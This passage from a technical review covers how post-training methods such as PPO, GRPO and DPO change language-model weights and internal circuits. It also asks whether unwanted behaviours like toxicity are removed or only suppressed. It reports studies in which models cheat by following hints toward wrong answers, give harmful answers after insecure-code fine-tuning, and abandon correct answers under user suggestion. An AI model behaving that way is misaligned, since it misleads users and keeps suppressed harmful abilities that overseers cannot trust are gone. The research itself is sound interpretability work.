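The retrained models did slightly better than the fully trained ones, averaging 41.9 instead of 40.3 with DPO and 72.2 instead of 69.8 with PRIME. They also ended up with similar weights. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights matched those of the fully trained model to within 0.00001, and with PRIME 90.5% did. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but that is weak evidence of a close match, because at the peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ a weight would typically need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

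The test shows that the changed weights were enough, but other weights might have worked too. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used GRPO to train randomly chosen subsets of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training a random 1% worked about as well as training everything, and nearly all of the 20 subsets they tried succeeded, though they shared very few weights. They used a learning rate 100 times higher for these subsets, and training collapsed more often. Performance fell sharply when they trained only 0.01% of the weights or fewer.

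Choosing the weights carefully made a large difference in another experiment. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, ranked each weight $\theta_i$ by how strongly it affects the probabilities of the model's own responses:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

This quantity, the Fisher information, doesn't depend on the reward, but it limits the size of the weight's expected gradient to $s\sqrt{F_i}$, where $s$ is the typical spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt. A weight with little effect on the model's likely responses therefore gets a small gradient whatever the reward is.

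Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math with a variant of GRPO. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher information gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Training random subsets of the same size worked much less well. Random subsets may have worked in Adewuyi and colleagues' experiments because the learning rate was higher, but the models and training data also differed.

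### What rounding hides in one update

Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight at one of these values has to move by about 0.00003 before it rounds to the next. As a rule of thumb, a change smaller than 1/256 of the weight's size is lost to rounding.

Adam usually moves a weight by about the learning rate or less in one step. With a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, that is only a tenth of the distance this weight has to move for its stored value to change, so the stored value stays the same. By the same rule, a step of this size can change only weights smaller than about 0.0008.

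Whether steps this small add up depends on the software. Many programs apply updates to a separate copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format, and round this copy to bfloat16 for each calculation. After eleven steps in the same direction, the float32 copy has moved by 0.000033, which is enough to change the rounded weight. If the steps keep cancelling out, the rounded weight may never change. Programs that update the bfloat16 weights directly lose every step of this size.

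Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect in GRPO runs on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using this learning rate. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared float32 and bfloat16 weights directly on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each GRPO update changed 99.5% of the float32 weights but only 0.6% of their bfloat16 versions. The share was 2.4% in another 16-bit format, which has three more bits for the fraction, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

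Rounding therefore explains why single updates look so sparse. The single-update figures can't be compared with the 80.8% for the PPO model, which covers a whole training run. If each update changed a new random 1% of the weights, only about 2% would be untouched after 400 updates. In real runs, updates keep changing many of the same weights. By the tenth update in Hu and colleagues' run, about three-quarters of the weights that changed had changed before.

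### Whole training runs

Rounding also affects how many weights change over a whole run. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report that when they repeated their training in full precision (float32), the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse. They give no figures for this, and their language-model runs used GRPO rather than PPO.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a measure designed for bfloat16 and still found a large difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical, rather than within a fixed tolerance. Over whole runs, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. In Klear-Reasoner 8B, which went through both stages, SFT left 0.6% of the weights unchanged and GRPO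 left 69.5% unchanged.

They argue that precision alone can't explain the difference. Common training software accumulates updates in float32, so small steps in the same direction would eventually become visible. But when they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Learning rates are usually higher in SFT, as they were in Zheng and colleagues' PPO work. Comparisons of released models don't control for this, so part of the difference may come from step size.

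The training data also seems to matter. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT on a model's own best responses, about 90% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports sparse updates in on-policy distillation too, even though that method gives feedback on every token. Sparse updates therefore don't require reinforcement learning or a single score for the whole response.

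The optimizer also has a large effect. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on math with PPO and a rule-based reward. With AdamW, a common version of Adam, 87.9% of the 8-billion-parameter policy's weights and 89.0% of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's were unchanged within the original tolerance. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), more than 99.9% were unchanged, and accuracy was about the same. Adam enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients, while SGD's steps for those weights are small enough to be lost in rounding. In the larger run, AdamW changed a much larger share of the value model's weights, about 61%, perhaps because that model had a new task to learn.

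### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues also compared which weights changed in five models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one layer's matrices, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

The changes from reinforcement learning were mostly outside the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions, while SFT tended to change those weights. Reinforcement learning also rotated the strongest directions less than SFT did. Zhu and colleagues think the structure of the pretrained network steers small on-policy updates away from these directions. But rounding could produce part of the pattern, because the weights that contribute most to these directions tend to be large, and bfloat16 can round away small changes to large weights.

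Rounding can badly mislead such an analysis, as a study of robot-control models shows. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning changed these models almost entirely through a small group of modules that track time steps. *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) traces this finding to the software, which kept those modules in float32 but updated the attention and feed-forward matrices directly in bfloat16. In the default runs, 91% to 97% of the entries in those matrices did not change. With a float32 copy of the matrices, 93% of the entries changed, and these changes accounted for the improvement in behaviour.

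### Why on-policy training forgets less

Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that sparse updates might help reinforcement learning preserve a model's earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this and proposed a different explanation, which they call RL's Razor. They argue that a new task can be solved in many ways, and on-policy training favours those closest to the starting policy.

In one study, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on math, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best tradeoffs each achieved between accuracy on the new task and scores on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO's benchmark scores barely changed, while SFT's fell, most sharply in the math experiment.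 The SFT solutions for math and chemistry came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so they may have differed a lot from what the Qwen model would have written.

Shenfeld and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small network that labels handwritten digits, where any even label counts as correct for an even digit. Suppose the network gives an image of a 4 the label "0" with probability 40%, "4" with 20%, and odd labels with the remaining 40%. Training could remove the odd labels and scale up the other two to 67% and 33%. The KL divergence of this policy from the old one is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. SFT on examples that always use "4" would also make every label correct, but it would move all the probability to "4", for a larger divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61.

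There is a proof that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the correct policy closest to the starting one. Real neural networks don't fully meet those conditions. The result fits the closed-form solution for the KL-penalised objective, in which responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities.

The KL divergence between the starting and final policies, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% with the language models. The training method mattered less than this divergence. SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting network's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's tradeoff between learning the new task and forgetting.

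Another experiment tested whether on-policy sampling or learning from incorrect responses reduced forgetting. On the chemistry questions, an on-policy method that learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learned from fixed sets of correct and incorrect responses, behaved like SFT. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from on-policy sampling.

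On-policy training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities. InstructGPT's scores on several language tests fell during PPO. A learned reward for many kinds of request may push a policy further from its starting point than a pass-or-fail reward on one task. However, a much stronger KL penalty did not restore the smallest model's scores, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that KL divergence on the training task determines forgetting.

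### What a small weight change says about behaviour

The size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effects. In the digit experiment, the total absolute change in the weights explained only 34% of the variation in forgetting, and the best weight-based measures explained 58%. Some large changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones did.

One reason is that small changes can add up. Suppose a unit in a network has 1,280 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, and training changes each of its weights by 0.00003. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the unit's output typically moves by about 0.001. If every change has the same sign as its input, the output moves by 0.038, about 36 times as much. Later layers can amplify these changes in output.

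The direction of a change matters as much as its size. Altaf added random noise to a model's weights, equal in size to the update from its post-training, and accuracy on grade-school math fell from 60% to 5%. The real update left the model working.

Even so, a small, well-directed update can leave much of a model's internal organisation in place. Shenfeld and colleagues ran unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs through their models before and after training, and measured how well the activations preserved which paragraphs were close together. On a scale where 1 means identical, GRPO scored 0.94 and SFT scored 0.56, although both had reached similar accuracy on the new task. This is better evidence of preservation than a count of unchanged weights, but it does not show whether the model lost an unwanted behaviour or merely stopped displaying it. GPT-2's weights also stay very similar after PPO, but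 that does not answer the question either.

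## Whether unwanted content is removed or suppressed

A model that stops writing insults after PPO may have lost the ability to write them, or it may still have the ability and rarely use it. Its everyday responses look the same either way. The difference matters because a suppressed behaviour can return after a small change to the model, whereas a model that had lost the behaviour would have to learn it again.

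*Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* (Anand and Getzen, 2024), a course project at Brown University, compared the internals of a GPT-2 model before and after PPO. The model had already been fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, and PPO was used to make its writing more positive. The reward came from DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify reviews as positive or negative, so the training used no human comparisons. On held-out prompts, the average positive-sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

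### Finding negative words in the weights

To find how GPT-2 represents negative sentiment, Anand and Getzen trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. They averaged the last layer's activations over all the tokens of a review to get a single vector $x$. A probe of this kind computes

$$P(\text{negative}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

Training the probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and the language model stays fixed. Suppose $x$ is (1, 0.5), $w$ is (2, −1) and $b$ is 0. The weighted sum is 1.5, so the probe gives an 82% probability that the review is negative. The vector $w$ is a direction in the activations, and the probe gives a higher probability to text whose activations lie further along it. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

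Anand and Getzen then looked for the same direction in the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers has thousands of neurons, and each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, both made of fixed weights. Leaving out constant terms, the layer adds this to the residual stream:

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the activation function. The key vector determines how strongly the neuron fires, and the value vector determines what the neuron adds to the layer's output. Geva and colleagues showed in 2022 how to read a value vector as words. Multiplying it by the model's final matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the vector promotes the tokens with the highest scores. If "bad" gets a score of 2 and the neuron fires at 0.5, the neuron directly adds 1 to the raw score of "bad". This makes the odds of "bad" relative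 to a word the vector doesn't affect about 2.7 times as high.

The value vectors closest to the probe's direction promoted negative words. One promoted "useless", "mediocre" and "worthless", and another "bad", "horrendous" and "problematic". Most of these vectors were in the second half of the network.

### What PPO changed in GPT-2

Nearly all of the weight vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, which means their direction changed by at most about 1.1 degrees. A vector that turned that far without changing length would have moved by about 2% of its length. The negative value vectors also promoted the same top words as before, but this adds little to the first result, because such a small change would rarely reorder those words.

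PPO changed the model's activations. Anand and Getzen used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to show which words the model would favour if it stopped there. After PPO, layers throughout the network, not only those near the end, promoted negative words less. However, some of the ten most negative value vectors fired more strongly than before. This surprised them, and they thought it might reflect some randomness in how they had chosen the vectors. They could still get the trained model to write negative text, so PPO had not removed the ability to produce it.

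PPO's objective does not favour removing an unwanted behaviour over suppressing it. The reward and the KL penalty depend only on the probabilities of responses, so a policy that has lost a behaviour scores the same as one that still has it but never shows it. A language model also needs negative words for many purposes, including praise such as "not bad".

The experiment used a small model from 2019, a classifier in place of human raters, and a single goal that a model can meet by changing its tone. Training a much larger model on human preferences across many kinds of request could change more of the network, but the experiment didn't test this.

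High cosine similarity can also hide important changes. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) applied SFT to a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on four tasks. The activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Chopra then passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a small number of active features. The similarity between these features was as low as 0.56 in a late layer.

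### Bypassing toxic neurons

Anand and Getzen modelled their study on an earlier study of DPO, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Lee and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2 on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They used a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy to pick out 128 toxic value vectors. To check that these vectors affected toxicity, they subtracted one of them from the residual stream at the last layer. The average toxicity of the model's responses to 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305, compared with 0.208 after DPO.

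DPO left the toxic neurons' key and value vectors almost unchanged, but the neurons fired less because their input had changed. For example, if a toxic neuron's key vector is (1, 1) and its input is (0.5, 0.3), their dot product is 0.8, which GPT-2's activation function converts to 0.63. If earlier layers shift the input by (−0.6, −0.4), the dot product becomes −0.2 and the activation −0.08, so the neuron writes almost nothing even though its weights are the same.

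Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and trace it to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contribute to it because inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations, which reverse the direction of the value vectors they multiply. If 1,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and each value vector moves by −0.02 along some direction, together they add 2 in that direction.

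Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. They also returned toxicity to its original level.

### More than a few toxic neurons

Later work supports the finding that the toxic vectors survive, but not the explanation that DPO works by suppressing them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained four models with DPO. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This did not reproduce most of the drop in toxicity, as it should have if these neurons were responsible for it.

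| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The rest of the drop came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of them contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, but the total fell. This suggests another explanation for the negative vectors that fired more in Anand and Getzen's model. If PPO works similarly, individual neurons can contribute more to the toxic direction as long as the total falls.

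*GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) also found that toxic vectors are only part of the cause of toxic output. Amplifying them made a model much more toxic, but suppressing them lowered its toxicity score by less than 0.08. Lee and colleagues got a larger drop by subtracting a single vector, probably because subtraction at the last layer counteracts everything added in that direction, whichever neuron it came from. A model with intact toxic vectors therefore still has one route to toxic text, but checking those vectors reveals little about its other routes.

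Removing toxicity deliberately is also difficult. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method for erasing knowledge worked poorly when adapted to toxicity, and attributes this to toxicity being spread across layers. It also cites a 2025 finding by Du and colleagues that post-training shifts the directions associated with refusal much more than those associated with truthfulness. Results for toxicity or sentiment may therefore not carry over to other behaviours.

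Yang and colleagues infer from the small, widespread shifts that harmful abilities are "thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose them, but they did not test this. A change spread over many neurons could instead be harder to undo than one confined to a few.

The image of a mask can also mislead by suggesting that RLHF puts a removable filter over a neutral core. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects this idea because training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the base model already reflects the biases of its data. The DPO studies agree that there is no separate filter to remove, but the lack of a filter doesn't mean that the old behaviour has gone.

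DPO can also reorganise a network substantially and still leave parts of it working against the preferred behaviour. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, gave Llama 3 8B 300 questions with supporting text that contradicted what the model had learned in training. The preferred answer was the one in the text. They switched off each of the 32 attention layers in turn to see whether it helped or hindered that answer. After DPO, an average of eight layers had switched between helping and hindering, but 11 still hindered the preferred answer.

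### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Intact weights are indirect evidence that a model still has an ability. A more direct test is whether the model relearns a behaviour faster than a model that never had it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small models whose abilities they controlled, and tested them after ordinary fine-tuning, without PPO.

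Jain and colleagues trained a model to count how often a chosen letter appeared in a string. The training questions were almost always about *a* and seldom about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that often contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. On those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding 1.

Fine-tuning seems to have suppressed the model's ability to count *a*s without removing it. When the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability and damaged the new one. A linear probe could still recover the number of *a*s from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the small addition made by fine-tuning a wrapper around the existing ability.

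Jain and colleagues also pretrained models to write simple children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. After one version of this fine-tuning, 12% of the stories still had a twist. The rate was also 12% for a control model that had seen no twists during pretraining. They then trained both models to write twists.

| Training steps | Model that had learned twists before | Control model |
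|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models' stories looked the same, but the first model had kept something that helped it relearn twists. This is better evidence of suppression than fast relearning alone, because the control shows how fast a model can learn twists from scratch.

Higher learning rates altered the original abilities more. PPO's low learning rates should therefore help preserve these abilities, though its many updates could counteract this. The wrappers were also more localised than the offset in Lee and colleagues' model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL term in methods such as DPO discourages large local changes and spreads the change across layers, but they did not vary the term to test this. Anand and Getzen call their own result a "wrapper", but the changes they saw throughout the network look more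 like an offset.

### Whether suppression lasts

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, suppressed the behaviour and then trained the models further. In one experiment, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers measured how often the hint changed an answer that was correct without it.

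| Stage | Suppressed with SFT | Suppressed with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| After suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| After 2,000 examples of cheating instead | 35.5% | 36.3% |

Some cheating returned even though the unrelated examples did not encourage it, but the rate stayed well below the original model's, so most of the suppression survived. The model first learned to cheat from 2,000 examples. After suppression, a similar number brought back only about half as much cheating. If the training settings were comparable, cheating was harder to teach after suppression than it was the first time, which is the opposite of what Jain and colleagues found with plot twists. One possible reason is that He and colleagues trained the models to answer correctly despite the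 hints, so the models had to unlearn that behavior before they could cheat again.

Results differed for a broader kind of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code made the same model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. SFT reduced this to 3.8% and GRPO to 3.2%. Further training on unrelated reasoning examples barely changed either figure, but training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.8% for the SFT model and only 6.3% for the GRPO model.

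He and colleagues' variant of GRPO kept the rate below 2%. The variant starts some responses partway through a bad answer, so the model learns to recover from one. Ordinary on-policy training seldom reaches such states once bad answers are rare, so it changes little about what the model would do there. PPO has the same limitation, though He and colleagues did not test it.

### Whether the model encodes its reward

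PPO may leave old content in place and also add something new, such as an internal record of what earned a reward. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked for such a record in three PPO-trained models with 70 to 160 million parameters. The reward for a text was the sum of its words' sentiment ratings, scaled down and capped. The ratings came from a published list in which people had scored each word from −4 to 4.

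Marks and colleagues swapped sentiment words in film reviews for positive, neutral and negative alternatives, and measured how far each swap moved the activations. They trained a linear probe to predict this distance, with a plus sign for positive words and a minus sign for negative ones. They then compared the probe's predictions with the ratings on which the reward was based.

The probe's predictions had the right sign for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones, but they ranked the words poorly. The rank correlations were 0.023, 0.042 and 0.093, and only the last, for Pythia-160m, was statistically significant. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.093 means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's probe accuracies above 99% are for models trained with DPO, where the probe only had to separate two classes of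 text.

Even the correct signs are weak evidence that the models learned anything about the reward from PPO. Marks and colleagues compared their probe with an untrained probe, but not with a probe on the same models before PPO. Language models can learn to distinguish positive words from negative ones in pretraining, and the probe may have detected that distinction.

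## Changes in circuits and features

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers change those activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one version of a prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a second version, but replace the output of one part of the network with that part's saved output. If the model then gives the same answer as on the first version, that part carried information that caused the two answers to differ.

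Suppose a model correctly answers C to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the user adds "I think the answer is B." Researchers can run the prompt with the hint again, replacing the output of one part of the network with that part's output from the prompt without the hint. If this restores answer C, that part carried at least some of the hint's effect. By testing many parts this way, researchers can find a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour.

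### Connections after PPO, GRPO and DPO

Patching becomes expensive when researchers want to test connections instead of single parts. Every attention or feed-forward part of a transformer reads what all the earlier parts added to the residual stream. A 32-layer model has 64 such parts, which gives about 2,000 connections, and removing them one at a time takes a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from one ordinary run and one calculation of gradients:

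$$I=-\,\nabla_{h}\mathcal{L}\cdot o$$

Here $o$ is the earlier part's output, $h$ is the later part's input and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Removing the connection subtracts $o$ from $h$, and the gradient shows roughly how the loss responds. If $o$ is (1, 3) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.1), their dot product is −0.1, so removing the connection would raise the loss by about 0.1. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, so it can be far off when $o$ is large.

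Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, applied this method to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a model before and after a final training stage. They used maths questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, and measured each model's loss on the opening of its own response, up to a cutoff between 3% and 50% of the average response length.

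They summarised the connection scores with three numbers. The average size of the scores shows how much the loss depends on a typical connection. Entropy measures how varied the scores are, and kurtosis measures how far a few extreme connections dominate. The kurtosis is 95 if one connection in 100 has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, but −2 if half have 1 and half have 0.

The PPO pair is a Mistral 7B model after SFT and the mathematics model from the comparison of weights, which was trained using an automatically trained step checker as the reward. The table shows each measure before and after PPO.

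| Questions | Cutoff | Average size (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3% | 0.009 → 0.036 | 0.034 → 0.016 | 422 → 528 |
| MATH | 10% | 6.76 → 7.71 | 0.141 → 0.209 | 451 → 307 |
| MATH | 30% | 4.49 → 4.92 | 0.041 → 0.286 | 335 → 265 |
| MATH | 50% | 3.58 → 4.05 | 0.045 → 0.322 | 285 → 220 |
| College Math | 3% | 0.002 → 0.012 | 0.025 → 0.011 | 481 → 860 |
| College Math | 10% | 8.23 → 9.06 | 0.165 → 0.161 | 380 → 264 |
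| College Math | 30% | 4.92 → 5.32 | 0.329 → 0.288 | 277 → 208 |
| College Math | 50% | 3.87 → 4.47 | 0.268 → 0.343 | 254 → 222 |
| GSM8K | 3% | 0.005 → 0.012 | 0.063 → 0.040 | 205 → 218 |
| GSM8K | 10% | 5.90 → 6.59 | 0.084 → 0.149 | 421 → 307 |
| GSM8K | 30% | 3.86 → 4.44 | 0.148 → 0.209 | 399 → 248 |
| GSM8K | 50% | 3.01 → 3.60 | 0.169 → 0.266 | 316 → 218 |

At cutoffs of 10% and above, the average size rose by 8% to 20% and kurtosis always fell, so the model relied on more of its connections and less on a few extreme ones. Entropy usually rose, but it fell on College Math at 10% and 30%. At 3%, the main pattern reversed, and entropy fell and kurtosis rose on all three sets of questions. The scores at 3% are also hundreds or thousands of times smaller than at 10%. This may be because these models open nearly every solution the same way, which leaves almost no loss for the connections to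 affect.

Two pairs trained with GRPO changed in mostly the same way. Kurtosis also fell in the DPO pair, but the average size barely changed, and entropy on College Math fell at three of the four cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy sampling, which exposes a model to many different solutions to each question.

However, they tested PPO only on Mistral, GRPO only on DeepSeek-Math and a distilled Qwen model, and DPO only on Qwen2.5. No model family was trained with more than one of the algorithms, so the differences could come from the models or their training data. The DPO model was also trained over several rounds with refreshed data, so it is a poor example of training on a fixed dataset. Its accuracy on MATH rose by 6.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the PPO model, so a model can get better at maths without these internal changes.

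The meaning of a larger score is also unclear. The score multiplies an earlier part's output by a gradient, which tends to be larger when the model is less certain of its next token, and each model was scored on its own text. A 10% rise could therefore reflect a change in the model's confidence or wording rather than stronger signals between its parts.

To test whether the internal changes cause the improvement, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2% at 0.6 but stalled at about 36.5% at 1.0, where the three internal measures also changed less in the middle of training. They interpret this as causal evidence, but temperature affects everything the model learns by changing the responses it trains on. A run that learned less would be expected to change less internally even if those changes didn't cause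 the improvement.

### A circuit that follows hints

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed a single circuit of attention heads through successive training stages. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several heads. Each head gives every earlier position in the text a weight and collects information from those positions in proportion to these weights, which are called its attention pattern.

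The behaviour was giving up a correct answer because of a hint. They added one of four hints to multiple-choice questions:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a fake earlier answer, presented as the model's own
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- a worked example that shows the same question with a wrong answer

In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers across the four hints. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen2.5 14B, where the best eight reversed 44%. The circuit matters much less outside multiple choice. On open questions, patching it reversed 16% of the switched answers in Gemma 2 2B and 7% in Llama 3.1 8B.

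#### Base models already follow hints

Whether training seems to create this behaviour depends on the prompt's format. In plain text, the Llama 3.1 8B base model switched to the hinted answer on 75% of questions, compared with 58% for Meta's instruction-tuned version. In chat format, with markers around each turn, the figures were 0% and 48%. The chat comparison is misleading because the base model rarely answers correctly in that format, so it has few correct answers to switch from. In plain text, instruction tuning clearly reduced switching in four of the six models tested.

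Gupta and colleagues also copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into the Tülu 3 SFT model. The SFT model then chose the hinted answer between 81% and 82% of the time, up from 80%, so those weights do not explain the difference between the two models. The heads' other weights or their inputs from earlier layers could explain it.

Very little training is enough to activate the circuit in chat format. The Llama 3.1 8B base model was fine-tuned on about 200 ordinary chat examples, none of which contained a hint. On questions selected because Meta's fine-tuned version switches to the hinted answer, the resulting models chose that answer 86% to 94% of the time. The full Tülu 3 SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so 80% of the time. Patching the same eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the new switches. Without a hint, however, the lightly tuned models answered about half of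 the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the full SFT model.

Putting eight ordinary chat exchanges before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%, without any further training. Shapira and colleagues show how a learned reward can favour agreement. Such a reward may well strengthen this behaviour, but the behaviour can appear in a chat model that was never trained with one.

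#### What the final stage changes

Gupta and colleagues used public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 to compare each model after DPO with the same model after reinforcement learning, the last training stage. They measured how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong answer. The effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, whose weights changed 45 times less in this stage than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

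Tülu 3's developers used PPO for this stage, but the rewards came from automatic checks, so the result is not evidence about training on human preferences. It is also unclear why rewarding correct answers would make a model easier to mislead. The tests did not include a comparison with an equal amount of another kind of further training, so reinforcement learning may not be the specific cause. The rest of the training also matters, since Meta's own instruction-tuned model, which shares Tülu 3's base model, was 15 to 16 points less affected by hints than the final Tülu 3.

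To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues swapped only the attention patterns in six middle layers between the two checkpoints. For example, a hint might raise the probability of the wrong answer by 20 points in the DPO model and 30 points in the final model. If the DPO model's figure rises to 27 with the final model's attention patterns, the swap has moved 70% of the difference. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, the swap moved 72% to 73% of the difference in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and 61% to 62% in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whichever checkpoint received the other's patterns. Without hints, the models still answered correctly.

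These percentages come from only 57 and 54 questions, and the first control test failed in Tülu 3. Random sets of layers that included layer 17, which contains a head with a strong influence on the final answer, moved 63% to 74%, about as much as the middle layers. Gupta and colleagues then tried 20 new random sets for each model, excluding layer 17 and the circuit's other layers, and all of them moved less than 30%. But they had discovered the role of layer 17 on the same questions, so the narrower claim needs a test on new ones.

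The researchers report 13 rules, set in advance, that their results did not meet. The table lists the eight most relevant to the circuit and the final stage. "Reader heads" are attention heads that usually attend most strongly to the hinted option's letter. In the attention-matching tests, the researchers scaled one checkpoint's attention to the hint until its reader heads behaved like the other checkpoint's.

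| Test | Rule set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest hints | A clear change in switching after the final stage | Both checkpoints already switched 98% to 100% of the time at two of three wordings, with no clear change at the third |
| First exchange of attention patterns | The middle layers move over twice as much as any control | Not met in Tülu 3 |
| Exchange with new kinds of hint | Both controls move less than 30% | One control in Tülu 3 moved 47% |
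| Attention matching in all layers | At least 60% moved in all four comparisons | One comparison moved 51% |
| Attention matching in the middle layers | At least 60% of the effect of matching in all layers | One comparison in OLMo 2 reached 54% |
| Attention matching in the reader heads alone | At least 60% moved | 36% to 37% in OLMo 2, nothing in Tülu 3 |
| Reader heads' attention on the standard hints | A clear increase after the final stage | No clear increase in Tülu 3 |
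| Scaling attention to the hint in base models | A larger hint effect at every step | A slight fall at the last step in OLMo 2 |

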